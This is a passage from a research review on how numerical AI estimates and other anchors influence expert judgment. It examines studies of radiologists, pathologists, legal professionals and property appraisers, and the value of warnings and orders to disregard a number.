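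*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these percentages to everyday practice, because the AI was simulated and its error rate artificial. The ten correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Those who followed it afterwards were not necessarily careless, although its 12 errors in 40 mammograms gave them many chances to notice a problem.

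In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both with and without AI annotations. When the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, the readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 40 of 90 readings, compared with 56 of 90 readings of the same scans without the AI. False alarms therefore made the readers more suspicious, though not at every level of experience. The AI's output was a mark on the scan, so this study does not measure the effect of a number either.

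*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, October 2026) comes closest to randomising the AI number that doctors see. The researchers gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 fictional breast-imaging cases, each with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" as a percentage. Every case had one version with a percentage that matched the view of two radiologists and another with a percentage 33 to 80 points away from it. The researchers randomly assigned which version each resident saw.

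The residents recommended the correct next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 84.0% of cases with a matching percentage and 67.3% of cases with a wrong one. They chose the correct BI-RADS category in 72.7% and 62.0% of cases, respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Both groups of reports described the same cases, so the wrong AI output, rather than the difficulty of the cases, probably caused the worse recommendations.

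The residents trusted the AI's percentages less when they were wrong. Their median confidence was 2 out of 5 for wrong percentages and 4 for those that matched the radiologists' view. Some residents evidently noticed a problem, but the group's accuracy still fell.

The percentage came with a short interpretation, so the experiment shows only their combined effect, and no group read the reports without AI output. The residents also never gave a probability, so the experiment didn't measure how far the percentage moved their estimates of the risk. A language model wrote the cases and percentages as instructed, and the two radiologists corrected any percentages that didn't fit, so no AI system had really assessed these patients.

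### Varying the source or the rules

Some experiments that seem to test AI figures keep the number the same and change only who supposedly produced it. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments, run with 1,019 Americans in late 2022. About 42% of participants had experience as lawyers or law students, 31% as paralegals, 29% in law enforcement and 3% as judges, with some overlap. Participants gave numerical answers in two of the experiments.

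In the experiment on reoffending, participants read profiles based on real defendants in Florida and estimated the probability that each would commit another felony within two years. They then saw advice and could revise their estimates. The advice supposedly came from an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of 286 people like themselves.

Most of these professionals (79%) gave the advice a weight below 0.5, so they mostly stuck to their own estimates. Dislike of algorithms does not explain this, since they gave the algorithm's advice about 6% more weight than the judge's, and the judge's about 12% more than the survey's. However, their final forecasts were only about one percentage point closer to the algorithm's advice than to the judge's, a difference that was not statistically significant.

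Participants' comments about algorithms were a poor predictor of how much they used the algorithm's advice. One participant changed every forecast to match the algorithm's, then wrote that algorithms were not very reliable for human behaviour. Another wrote that algorithms were good but gave the advice no weight.

In the sentencing experiment, a defendant with no criminal record had pleaded guilty to conspiracy to transport cocaine, and the guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years. Everyone read a recommendation of two years and then chose a sentence between 1 and 20 years. Participants stayed closer to the recommendation when it came from a probation officer or prosecutor than when it came from a judge or an algorithm. The judge and the algorithm had about the same influence. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that a prosecutor who asks for a light sentence may be especially persuasive because prosecutors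 usually want heavy ones. Since everyone saw the same recommendation, the experiment can't show how much the two-year figure lowered the sentences.

In the remaining experiment, participants decided whether to issue a search warrant after an identification that was "75% (probable)" certain. They answered on a five-point scale from extremely unlikely to extremely likely, so they gave no numerical estimate that the 75% could shift. Support for the warrant was about 5% higher when the identification came from facial recognition software than when it came from an anonymous informant, and about the same as for an eyewitness.

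In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert*, an experiment on the 2024 Olympic Games, participants estimated teams' chances of winning. Some first saw a probability that was deliberately too high or too low, labeled as coming from an AI or an expert. The others saw no number, and their estimates were too high on average. Among participants who saw a number, estimates moved toward it under both labels, and slightly further under the AI label. The experiment tested sports predictions, not professionals' estimates in their own field.

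Experiments that randomise a numerical AI estimate for auditors, teachers or peer reviewers are hard to find. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference with over 24,000 submissions, but the trial randomised the rules for using language models rather than an AI estimate. Some reviewers could not use language models. Others could use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge a paper's quality. The average scores under the two policies were almost identical, at 3.31 and 3.32.

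The trial did not show anyone an AI score, so it did not test whether AI scores influence reviewers. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy reported at least one prohibited use.

### What each design can identify

| Study | What the researchers compared | Expert's answer | What the comparison identifies |
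|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | Working alone and, two weeks later, with an AI | Percentage | The combined effect of the AI and a second look |
| Pálfi and colleagues | Estimates just before and just after seeing a risk score | Percentage | How far GPs move, but not whether they become more accurate |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct and wrong suggestions | Category | The gap between good and bad advice |
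| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* | The same scans with and without AI marks | Rating of suspicion | The effect of false alarms |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Matching and wrong percentages, assigned at random | Category and next step | The harm from a wrong percentage compared with a matching one |
| Kennedy and colleagues | The same advice from different sources | Probability, five-point scale or years | The effect of the label |
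| Kim and colleagues | Two policies on using language models | Review score | The effect of the policy |

Only the studies of pathologists and GPs let us compare the weight experts gave a machine's numerical estimate with the weight that was justified. The GPs' weight is the better measure of how far experts moved toward the machine's estimate, because the GPs revised their own estimates straight away. The pathology study is better for judging whether moving helped, because its images had reference values that did not come from the AI. The studies with planted errors give the strongest evidence that wrong output causes wrong answers, but the doctors in them chose categories or treatments rather than estimating numbers.

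A small change to the pathology experiment would fill much of this gap. In the second round, the researchers could hide the AI's estimate for a randomly chosen half of the images. Any weight their formula put on the hidden estimates would be due to the second look, and the additional weight on the visible ones would be due to seeing the AI's estimates.

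## Does expertise reduce the pull?

Most of the experiments with AI figures tested only professionals, so they can't show whether non-experts would have moved further. Older anchoring research compares experts with non-experts, but "expert" can mean someone with a professional title, many years of practice, or detailed knowledge of the quantity in question. These don't always go together. An official who has reviewed budgets for twenty years may never have costed an insulation programme, while a new analyst may have just worked through the invoices from fifty of them. Knowledge of the quantity seems to reduce anchoring, but there is much less evidence that a title or a long career does.

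### Professional status

The largest comparison comes from law. Legal professionals might be expected to resist anchors, because their training teaches them to set aside irrelevant information and past cases give them other numbers to work from. Bystranowski and colleagues tested this with data from 2,177 professionals and 6,372 laypeople:

| Comparison | Professionals | Laypeople | p-value of the difference |
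|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor against no anchor | d = 0.49 | d = 0.64 | 0.30 |
| High anchor against low anchor | d = 0.84 | d = 0.94 | 0.54 |

The professionals moved slightly less in both comparisons, but chance could easily explain differences of this size. The data also don't rule out that expertise protects against anchoring. In the comparison with no anchor, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 0.67 for professionals and from 0.41 to 0.86 for laypeople. The professional group included 244 law students, who may have made the two groups look more alike than they are.

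In *The Anchoring Effect*, a meta-analysis written as a doctoral dissertation at Michigan State University, Townson (2019) reached the opposite conclusion, that expertise makes anchoring worse. The meta-analysis covered many subjects besides law and measured each effect as a correlation between the anchor and the estimate. The average correlation was 0.504 in 14 groups of experts and 0.378 in 50 groups of amateurs (d of about 1.17 and 0.82), a statistically significant difference.

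That conclusion depends heavily on one study of 191 doctors, which had a correlation of 0.73. Without it, the experts' average falls to about 0.43. Some of the classifications are also odd. For example, 59 university students estimated the rent of a student apartment, but Townson counted them as legal experts, apparently because their experiment appeared in a paper partly about sentencing.

In law, Townson still found a higher correlation for experts, at 0.439 compared with 0.362 for non-experts. But seven of the eight expert groups came from experiments by Birte Englich and her colleagues in Germany. Townson left out studies that compared a single anchor with no anchor, including several of the experiments with American judges that Bystranowski and colleagues used.

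Both meta-analyses also mostly compare experts in one experiment with laypeople in another, who answered different questions after seeing different anchors. If researchers tend to give experts anchors that look more credible, experts will seem more susceptible than they are.

A larger effect size among experts may partly reflect their closer agreement, because effect size depends on how much estimates vary within each group as well as on how far the anchor moves them. If experts' estimates vary half as much as laypeople's, an anchor that moves both groups equally far produces an effect size twice as large among the experts. Townson expected experts' answers to vary less but had no way to correct for this.

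Comparisons within a single research project avoid some of these problems. Working in the field made little difference in Northcraft and Neale's house valuations, for which Townson reports correlations of 0.60 and 0.52 for the estate agents in the two experiments, and 0.64 and 0.60 for the students. It made a large difference in a finance project by Kaustia, Alho and Puttonen, where the correlation was 0.27 for professionals and 0.63 for amateurs.

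Negotiation research is sometimes cited as evidence that experience reduces anchoring. Orr and Guthrie's *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* combined experiments in which people bargained over a price after seeing an opening offer or another initial figure. The correlation between that figure and the agreed price was 0.37 for experienced negotiators and 0.51 for novices, but the confidence intervals overlapped and very few studies had experienced participants.

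The figure of 0.37 is also hard to reproduce. The article's table marks only two groups as experts: 29 managers (correlation 0.78) and 60 car mechanics and dealers (0.39). Their average, weighted by group size, is about 0.52, no lower than the novices' figure. A footnote attributes the managers to a different experiment, which had a correlation of 0.30, so the table may mark the wrong experiment. The result depends on how the researchers classified one small study.

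Orr and Guthrie also describe a survey in which the anchor had little effect on professionals' estimates. Insurance specialists estimated the most an insurer should pay to settle a road accident claim. Those who read that the policy covered up to $150,000 recommended $51,111 on average, and those who read that it covered up to $500,000 recommended $79,352, which gives an anchoring index of only 0.08. But nobody gave the same case to laypeople, so the low index may come from the case rather than from the specialists' expertise.

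### Years of experience

In the pathology study, Rosbach and colleagues measured how much each participant relied on the AI's estimates of tumour cell percentages. Reliance averaged about 0.5 and fell by 0.06 for each step up in experience band, so a pathologist two bands above another would be expected to score about 0.12 lower.

This could mean that experience protects pathologists from anchoring, but it could also mean that more experienced pathologists make smaller errors on their own and so should give the AI less weight. Suppose a junior pathologist is typically wrong by 15 percentage points, a senior one by 10 and the AI by 12, and that their errors are unrelated. The justified weight on the AI's estimate is then 0.61 for the junior and 0.41 for the senior. This drop of 0.20 is larger than the 0.12 predicted for two experience bands, so a senior pathologist who relies on the AI less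 than a junior one may still be relying on it too much.

The second look at the images could also produce the pattern. If less experienced participants made more erratic first estimates, a second look would have corrected those estimates more. With only 28 participants, a few unusual people could have strongly influenced the coefficient.

Studies of property professionals show no clear sign that practice removes the pull. The 170 professionals in the Polish study by Kazak and colleagues had an anchoring index of 46%, and in Northcraft and Neale's study, agents' estimates moved nearly as far as students'. These results are group averages, so they don't show whether a valuer with thirty years' experience is anchored less than one with three.

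Experience may help most when people regularly find out how wrong their estimates were. A pathologist who estimates tumour cells by eye seldom gets an exact count, and a judge never learns the correct sentence. A cost estimator can compare a forecast with the final bill, but often only years later and after the programme has changed. When feedback is rare or late, a long career may make people more confident without improving their estimates.

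### Knowledge of the quantity

The evidence that expertise reduces anchoring is stronger when researchers measure what people know about the question. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, people who rated their own knowledge of the topic more highly showed less anchoring. *50 Years of Anchoring* reports the same association across the published literature. But people who say they know a topic well may differ in other ways, such as being more confident or paying closer attention.

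Smith, Windschitl and Bruchmann (2013), in *Knowledge matters*, addressed several of these alternatives in four studies. People who knew more showed smaller anchoring effects, whether the researchers measured knowledge by self-ratings or by an objective test. The researchers also asked people in the United States and India about both countries, and participants tended to show less anchoring on questions about their own. A general difference between Americans and Indians cannot explain this result, because each group was better informed on half of the questions. The best evidence that knowledge itself reduces anchoring comes from another study, in which the researchers gave participants information designed to increase their knowledge and anchoring decreased.

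Knowing the usual range of a quantity should reduce the pull more than knowing only how cases rank. An official may know that insulating solid walls costs more than insulating lofts, and so be able to rank ten programmes by cost, but still have no reason to doubt a figure of 1,000 million for any one of them. The official would have a reason if they knew that similar programmes have usually cost between 300 and 500 million. Judges may be like the official who can only rank programmes, because they have no fixed way to convert a crime's seriousness into a sentence in months.

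Two experiments with property appraisers suggest that local knowledge matters in professional work too. In *An Investigation into the Impact of Previous Expert Value Estimates*, Diaz (1997) asked apprentice and expert appraisers to value vacant industrial land. Some first saw an anonymous expert's valuation of it. Their valuations differed from the others' in the direction expected from anchoring, but the difference was not statistically significant. Diaz had expected strong evidence of influence and concluded that anchoring might be subtler than people generally believed.

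Diaz and Hansz (1997), in *How valuers use the value opinions of others*, then repeated the test with appraisers who didn't know the area. Some saw an anonymous expert's value, and a control group saw none. This time the expert's value influenced the appraisers. The obvious interpretation is that professionals turn to someone else's figure only in markets they don't know.

A significant result in one experiment and a non-significant one in another do not prove that the effects differ, because the pull in the familiar area could have been nearly as large but harder to detect. Even if the difference is real, the appraisers in the unfamiliar area may have been right to move toward the other expert's value. Suppose an appraiser's typical error is 10% in a familiar market and 30% in an unfamiliar one, while the other expert's is 15% in both. If their errors are unrelated, the justified weight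 on the other expert's value is about 0.31 in the familiar market and 0.80 in the unfamiliar one.

Research on knowledge is harder to interpret when the anchor carries information, because knowledge may reduce the error people make with the number, or it may only reduce how much they need it. Experiments with random anchors are clearer, because moving less toward a random number is always an improvement.

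Training in a method might also help. In *Anchor effects in appraisals*, Palm and Bengtsson (2026) put a randomly assigned high or low anchor into the final exams of property valuation courses at two Swedish universities, where students had to value a property from comparable sales. The anchor had a significant effect on students from social science programmes but not on engineering students. Palm and Bengtsson attribute this difference to the engineers' training in working with models. But the students had chosen their programmes, so the engineers may have been better with numbers before they started. None of the participants was a professional yet.

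### Experts in good and bad moods

*Moody experts* (Englich and Soder, 2009), one of the few studies to give experts and laypeople the same task, found that how the two groups compared depended on participants' mood. The 163 participants, recruited in Germany, were either junior lawyers who had recently gained their degrees and their first experience as judges, or students of subjects other than law. They spent about ten minutes describing a happy or sad event from their own lives, then sentenced a shoplifter after reading a prosecutor's demand for three or nine months on probation.

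| Group | Average sentence after a demand for 3 months | After a demand for 9 months | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad students | 3.07 months | 6.19 months | 0.52 |
| Happy students | 5.02 months | 5.28 months | 0.04 |
| Sad lawyers | 4.85 months | 7.44 months | 0.43 |
| Happy lawyers | 5.42 months | 8.60 months | 0.53 |

The lawyers moved toward the demand whether they were happy or sad, while the students did so only when sad. The lawyers were also more certain of their sentencing decisions, at 6.36 on a nine-point scale compared with 4.82 for the students. Experts can evidently be confident in a judgment that an anchor has influenced.

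Englich and Soder explain the pattern by how thoroughly people think about the anchor. Sadness tends to make people examine information more carefully, which, on the selective accessibility account, brings to mind more reasons that fit the anchor. Experts have established ways of working through problems in their field, so their mood should matter less.

A second experiment timed how long students spent on the comparison question. Some estimated the height of the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin, which they knew little about, and others estimated the average rent of a student apartment, which was close to their daily lives. For the Gate, happy participants spent less time on the comparison and showed no reliable anchoring. For the rent, mood did not affect the time they spent, and both happy and sad participants moved toward the anchor.

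If this explanation is right, the happy non-experts resisted the number because they paid it little attention. That does no harm when the number is random, but it would make them miss useful information in a well-founded AI estimate.

There are good reasons not to rely on the mood result. The combined effect of mood, expertise and anchor was only just significant in both experiments, with about 20 people per condition in the first and 14 in the second. The explanation relies on selective accessibility, which has done poorly in later tests. In replications by Röseler and colleagues, none of the factors expected to strengthen or weaken anchoring had a detectable effect. The finding that the lawyers were anchored is more reliable than the finding that mood made no difference to them.

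### Choosing experts who resist anchors

An organisation might try to avoid these uncertainties by testing its own staff and giving AI estimates only to those who seem to resist anchors. The test would have to identify a stable trait, so that someone who resisted an anchor on one question would tend to resist it on others. Röseler and colleagues looked for such a trait in 41 studies with 9,825 participants. They scored each person's susceptibility on several questions, and the average correlation between scores on different questions was about 0.13.

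With a correlation that low, an analyst who appears one standard deviation more resistant than average on one question would on average be only 0.13 standard deviations more resistant on the next. Most of the apparent resistance would be luck, such as happening to know the answer or having a first guess far from the anchor. Choosing the best performers on a short test would therefore mostly select lucky people.

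A longer test could average out some of the luck. If every question were equally useful, about 16 would bring reliability to 0.7, a common minimum. But a longer test helps only if its questions measure susceptibility to anchoring, and Röseler and colleagues found that the more consistent scores usually measured something else. On a test that uses only high anchors, for example, a person who tends to give high estimates will finish close to the anchor on every question and look consistently susceptible, even if the anchors have no influence.

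None of the datasets contained estimates from experts. Experts might differ from one another more consistently than members of the public do, especially on questions in their own field, but nobody has shown this. If they do, a person's score might reflect knowledge of those particular questions, which an organisation could test directly.

Weight on advice is easier to measure reliably, since some people consistently move further than others toward someone else's figure. Röseler and colleagues excluded these scores because a person's first estimate can also act as an anchor. Someone with a low weight has stayed close to their own number, perhaps only because they are anchored on it instead of the adviser's. An organisation that selected people with low weights could end up with those least willing to learn from a good AI system.

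### Small pulls and good judgment

Measuring only how strongly advice pulls on experts' estimates can make poor forecasters look good. In Logg and colleagues' study, national security professionals gave advice little weight, and they made worse forecasts than laypeople when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm.

Suppose two officials each estimate that a programme will cost 400 million, and an AI system then estimates 1,000 million. The first official gives the AI's figure a weight of 0.1 and revises the estimate to 460 million. The second gives it a weight of 0.5 and revises the estimate to 700 million. If the programme costs 900 million, the first official is wrong by 440 million and the second by 200 million. If it costs 450 million, the first is wrong by 10 million and the second by 250 million.

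An expert with useful knowledge would move a long way toward an accurate AI estimate and hardly at all toward a wrong one. To find such experts, an organisation would have to test its staff on many finished projects, giving them accurate AI estimates for some and wrong ones for others, and compare their final figures with the actual costs.

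## Does an implausible figure pull less?

To reject a wrong AI estimate, an expert has to notice a problem with it. Suppose the official expects an insulation programme to cost 400 million and the AI estimates 4,000 million. The size of the estimate is an obvious warning. The official might also know that the system has a poor record on housing, or find it odd that the estimate is precise to the dollar.

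These clues involve three properties that people often confuse. Extremity is how far the number is from what the expert would otherwise have estimated. Diagnosticity is how much information the number carries, which depends on where it came from. Precision is how exactly the number is written. They can vary independently. A wheel of fortune may stop at a reasonable number, and a good forecasting system may produce a startling figure that turns out to be right. Writing $4,000 million as $4,000,217,350 makes it more precise but hardly more extreme.

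### Extreme figures

Whether extreme figures pull more or less depends partly on how researchers measure the pull. Suppose that officials who see no AI estimate put a programme's cost at 100 million on average, and that this is also the true cost. Other officials see an AI estimate of either 150 million or 1,000 million:

| AI estimate | Officials' average estimate | Total shift | Distance to the AI estimate | Share of the distance covered |
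|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 120 million | 20 million | 50 million | 40% |
| 1,000 million | 190 million | 90 million | 900 million | 10% |

Measured as a share of the distance, the extreme estimate has a quarter of the pull of the plausible one. But it leaves the officials wrong by 90 million instead of 20 million, and the budget depends on the total error.

Something similar happened with the Ohio judges who set damages for a teacher's lost arm. Their median award was $750,000 when no figure came up, $500,000 when the teacher mentioned a television award of $150,000, and $1 million when the teacher mentioned one of $10 million. Each remark shifted the median by $250,000, which is 42% of the distance to the low figure but less than 3% of the distance to the high one. For the same experiment, Bystranowski and colleagues list effect sizes, measured in units of spread, of 0.33 for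 the low remark and 0.14 for the high one. Comparing shares of the distance somewhat favors the low remark, because an award can't fall below zero and a low figure can therefore never be very far away.

Larger bodies of evidence seem to disagree about extremity. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, more extreme anchors produced larger effects. In the legal experiments, anchors of medium size did:

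| Size of anchor | Effect compared with no anchor (95% confidence interval) | Number of effects | Effect of high compared with low anchor (95% confidence interval) | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.43 (0.01 to 0.85) | 4 | 0.82 (0.18 to 1.45) | 5 |
| Medium | 0.59 (0.43 to 0.77) | 42 | 1.00 (0.77 to 1.23) | 25 |
| High | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.49) | 5 | 0.77 (−0.42 to 1.95) | 7 |

Both projects used effect sizes, which reflect the total shift. Their disagreement therefore doesn't come from one measuring the total shift and the other measuring the share of the distance.

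The differences in effect between anchor sizes may be due to chance, since few of the legal effects involved high anchors and none of the differences was statistically significant. Bystranowski and colleagues also classified anchors by their size relative to those in other experiments, not by whether anyone found them implausible. A demand for $10 million is large, but it may be reasonable for a catastrophic injury. Whether a number is extreme can also depend on the measure used. The proposed prices in the Polish property study were six standard deviations from the five experts' average, but only 36% above or below it.

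Another possibility is that extreme anchors divide people. Suppose that estimates typically spread by 20 million when officials see no AI figure or see 150 million. The shift from 100 to 120 million is then an effect size of 1.0. If some officials reject the figure of 1,000 million and others largely accept it, their estimates might spread by 200 million. When this spread is pooled with the 20 million for officials who see no figure, the shift from 100 to 190 million is an effect size of about 0.63, although it is more than four times as large in money. Nobody can tell from the published effect sizes whether this happened in the legal experiments.

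Townson compared experiments whose researchers described their anchors as extreme or implausible with experiments that used realistic ones. The average correlation between anchor and estimate was 0.420 for extreme anchors and 0.473 for realistic ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The extreme group includes the study of 191 doctors that distorted Townson's result on expertise, and without that study the group's average falls to about 0.37. Even so, implausible anchors evidently kept much of their influence.

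Legal researchers have argued for decades about whether an absurd demand backfires by making the plaintiff less credible. The evidence is unclear enough that Bystranowski and colleagues cite the same two papers, by Malouff and Schutte and by Marti and Wissler, in support of both answers. In Townson's data, the effect in Marti and Wissler's experiments was weaker with extreme demands (a correlation of 0.31) than with plausible ones (0.45), but it did not reverse.

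Only research on advice has measured the total shift and the share together. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) asked students to estimate quantities such as the distance between two European capitals. The students then saw advice that supposedly came from an earlier participant. A computer actually calculated it from each student's own first estimate, so the researchers could control the gap between the two. The advice was 5% to 75% higher or lower in the first experiment, which had 27 students, and up to 150% higher in a later one with 39.

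The average movement grew in a nearly straight line as the advice got further from the student's first estimate, and showed no sign of levelling off at 150%. The weight on advice rose at first and then slowly declined. It was low for very close advice because students usually kept their first estimate (about 80% of the time when the advice was closest). The decline was clear when the adviser had supposedly ranked 7th out of 100 for accuracy but barely visible when the adviser had supposedly ranked 78th, perhaps because students gave that advice less weight to begin with.

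These results match the example of 150 and 1,000 million, in which the total grows as the share shrinks, but they cover a much narrower range. Advice that is 150% higher is two and a half times the student's estimate, whereas a misplaced decimal makes a figure ten times too large. The students also believed the advice came from a person.

Giving less weight to a distant figure can be good judgment. Suppose the official and the AI system both have a typical error of 100 million, and their errors are unrelated. The simple formula for the justified weight then gives 0.5, so an official's estimate of 400 million and an AI estimate of 4,000 million would combine to 2,200 million. That result is absurd, because the two estimates should typically differ by about 140 million. A gap of 3,600 million almost certainly means that one of them contains a gross mistake, which the formula doesn't account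 for. If the official has checked their own working, the right weight on 4,000 million is close to zero.

### Numbers from better and worse sources

The evidence on sources is more consistent. Random numbers have smaller effects on average. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports that effects are also smaller or absent when the anchor measures something else, such as a length shown before a price, or when people just happen to see it. Less diagnostic anchors also had smaller effects in the metastudy.

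The legal results support the same conclusion, but only weakly. Bystranowski and colleagues called an anchor irrelevant if it gave no information about the case or if judges were legally required to ignore it. Potentially relevant anchors were numbers that one of the parties put forward, such as a plaintiff's demand.

| Type of anchor | Effect compared with no anchor | Effect of high compared with low anchor |
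|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Potentially relevant | 0.57 | 1.08 |
| Relevant | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The differences were not statistically significant, and the 0.65 for relevant anchors comes from only two effects. The categories also blur the distinction between informative and uninformative anchors, because a settlement demand can be inadmissible and still informative. Townson apparently counted one such demand as meaningful, but it would be irrelevant under Bystranowski and colleagues' rules.

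Three research projects offer a cleaner comparison, because each gave laypeople the same case with a meaningful or a meaningless version of the anchor. In work by Valerie Hans and colleagues, for instance, a sum of money could represent years of median income or the cost of renovating the courtroom. Townson reports these correlations between anchor and estimate:

| Project | Meaningful anchor | Meaningless anchor |
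|---|---|---|
| Glöckner and Englich | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Hans and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Reyna and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.19 |

All three favour the meaningful anchor, though each correlation is based on only about 44 to 88 people. An earlier experiment by Glöckner and Englich, which compared anchors with no anchor, found no such advantage. The effect size was 0.69 for an irrelevant number, 0.66 for a prosecutor's and 0.54 for a judge's.

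These findings support the argument that experts who are influenced by a dice roll will be influenced at least as much by an AI estimate, since the estimate is normally more informative. But the larger influence can involve a smaller error. Suppose officials give a random number a weight of 0.2 when the justified weight is zero, and an AI estimate a weight of 0.5 when the justified weight is 0.4. They overweight the random number by 0.2 and the AI estimate by only 0.1.

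The danger is greatest when an AI estimate seems more informative than it is. A system might have an excellent record on loft insulation but little data on heat pumps. The official would probably still trust its heat pump estimate, even though that estimate would deserve less weight.

### Exact figures

In the metastudy, the precision of an anchor had little or no effect on its strength, although an exact number might be expected to have more influence than a round one because it looks calculated.

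Some research on prices has found that exact figures anchor people more strongly than round ones. In experiments, people adjusted less from a price of $4,988 than from one of $5,000. Among 12,581 home sales in Florida, houses with exact list prices also sold closer to those prices. One explanation is that people adjust in smaller steps from an exact number than from a round one. The house sales are weak evidence for this, because sellers who set exact prices may know more about their homes' value or be less willing to bargain.

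Experts may react differently from amateurs. In negotiation experiments, more precise opening offers influenced amateurs more strongly, but for experts the effect eventually reversed. The experts took excessive precision as a sign that the other side didn't know the market. A rationale that made the other side seem competent prevented the reversal.

Experts may not judge an AI system this way, because software often prints every digit by default, whereas a seller who asks for $412,386.17 has chosen to include the cents. The extra digits are also little evidence of accuracy. If an AI system's typical error is 200 million dollars, the official learns almost nothing more from "1,037,412,886 dollars" than from "about 1,000 million dollars".

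### AI errors that look reasonable

No published experiment seems to have varied how plausible an AI system's number looked to experts. The experiment on radiology residents came close, but it compared wrong cancer risks with matching ones, not slightly wrong ones with wildly wrong ones. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study gave less weight to AI estimates that were less accurate than their own, but an inaccurate estimate can still look plausible.

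The likely effect of AI errors therefore has to be inferred from research on other anchors. Strack and Mussweiler (1997) pointed out that anchoring often occurs when the anchor seems as plausible as the true value. An AI figure within the expected range gives the expert no reason to discard it. Suppose a programme will cost 400 million and the AI gives a plausible but wrong estimate of 520 million. An official who would have been right alone but gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.4 will write 448 million.

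An AI figure very close to the expert's own may make the expert overconfident without changing the estimate. In the first experiment by Schultze and colleagues, students became more confident after seeing advice near their own estimate, though they usually left the estimate unchanged. The gain in confidence disappeared once the advice was 35% to 40% away. If the official's estimate and the AI's both come from the same outdated survey, their agreement could make the official more confident in a wrong figure.

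A misplaced decimal is easier to notice, at least for an official who knows what such programmes usually cost. The official may even recognise that 4,000 million should have been 400 million. The same slip could be harder to spot in a probability, since it might turn 30% into 3%, which is still a possible answer.

A figure can affect people's estimates even when they notice that it is wrong. People asked whether Gandhi died at the age of 214 give higher estimates of his age at death than people asked whether he died at 86. When a figure is as extreme as 4,000 million, even a very small weight on it causes a large error. A weight of just 1.3% would produce the same error of 48 million as the plausible estimate did, because 1.3% of 3,600 million is about 48 million. The official would have to discard the absurd figure almost completely to make a smaller error than that.

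The total error from each kind of mistake also depends on how often it occurs and how often people catch it. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 AI estimates are too high by 120 million and five have a misplaced decimal that adds 3,600 million. Officials catch and fully discard four of the five, but give every other wrong estimate a weight of 0.4. The plausible errors add a total of 9,600 million to the officials' estimates, and the one uncaught decimal error adds 1,440 million. A colleague reviewing the budgets might well question a programme listed at 1,840 million instead of 400 million, but would have little reason to question one listed at 448 million.

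## Do warnings and other safeguards work?

Experts often fail to notice that an AI estimate is wrong, so organisations need safeguards that work even when nobody spots the mistake. Warnings are the cheapest safeguard, but they have a poor record. Changing what experts see first, or what kind of answer they give, looks more promising, though researchers have tested most of these methods on students or the general public.

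### What a warning can tell an expert

An official who receives an AI estimate of 1,000 million could get any of four warnings:

- The number is random.
- People tend to anchor on numbers they have seen.
- The rules forbid using the number.
- The AI system's estimates have typically been wrong by a stated amount.

Only the last gives the official a reason to move partway toward the number. The first and third are reasons to ignore it, and the second gives no information about this particular number.

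Telling people that a number is random does not reliably protect them from anchoring. German judges and prosecutors moved about a third of the way toward a demand they knew was random. General warnings about anchoring have done little better. Forewarning made no detectable difference in the replications by Röseler and colleagues. *Reducing Property Appraisal Bias with Decision Support Systems* (Evans, Lausberg and Sui Sang How, 2019) describes a property experiment by George and colleagues in which a warning alone was also not enough.

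One likely reason is that a general warning doesn't tell people how much to correct. An official who has estimated 640 million and then hears about anchoring still doesn't know whether the AI estimate raised that figure by 200 million or not at all.

Stein and Drouin (2018) compared ignoring, identifying and countering an anchor in a legal case. Bystranowski and colleagues list the difference between high and low anchors as d = 0.25 for "ignore", 0.21 for "identify" and 0.76 for "counter", with about 120 people in each comparison. The average for legal experiments of this kind is 0.91, but it comes from other cases with other anchors, so the lower figures for "ignore" and "identify" may not mean that those responses worked. Identifying the anchor did no better than ignoring it. If "ignore" meant only that nobody responded to the anchor, 0.25 is the effect with no safeguard, and identifying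 the anchor barely reduced it.

### Orders to disregard a number

In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) tested whether 265 sitting judges could ignore several kinds of inadmissible information. One was the plaintiff's settlement demand, which affected the judges' awards even after a reminder that it was inadmissible. Bystranowski and colleagues estimated its effect at d = 0.58 for the low demand and 0.86 for the high one.

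The rule may still have reduced the demand's influence on the judges. The researchers couldn't measure this, because every judge who saw the demand also saw the reminder, and they were compared only with judges who saw no demand.

The studies of mock jurors that Wistrich and colleagues review have found almost every possible result. In an early experiment, juries awarded $37,000 on average when they heard without objection that the defendant had insurance, and $46,000 when a judge told them to disregard that fact, perhaps because the fuss drew attention to it.

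Whether jurors follow an order to disregard evidence may depend on the reason for the order. Kassin and Sommers gave college students a murder case. Without a recording of the defendant's incriminating remarks, 24% convicted, and when the recording was admissible, 79% did. When the judge excluded it because the police had no warrant, 55% still convicted, but when the judge excluded it because it was barely audible, 24% did. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* cites a meta-analysis which also found that, for evidence that favoured the prosecution, instructions to disregard it worked less well if they gave no reason or said that it was illegally obtained. However, another experiment found that an explanation didn't help.

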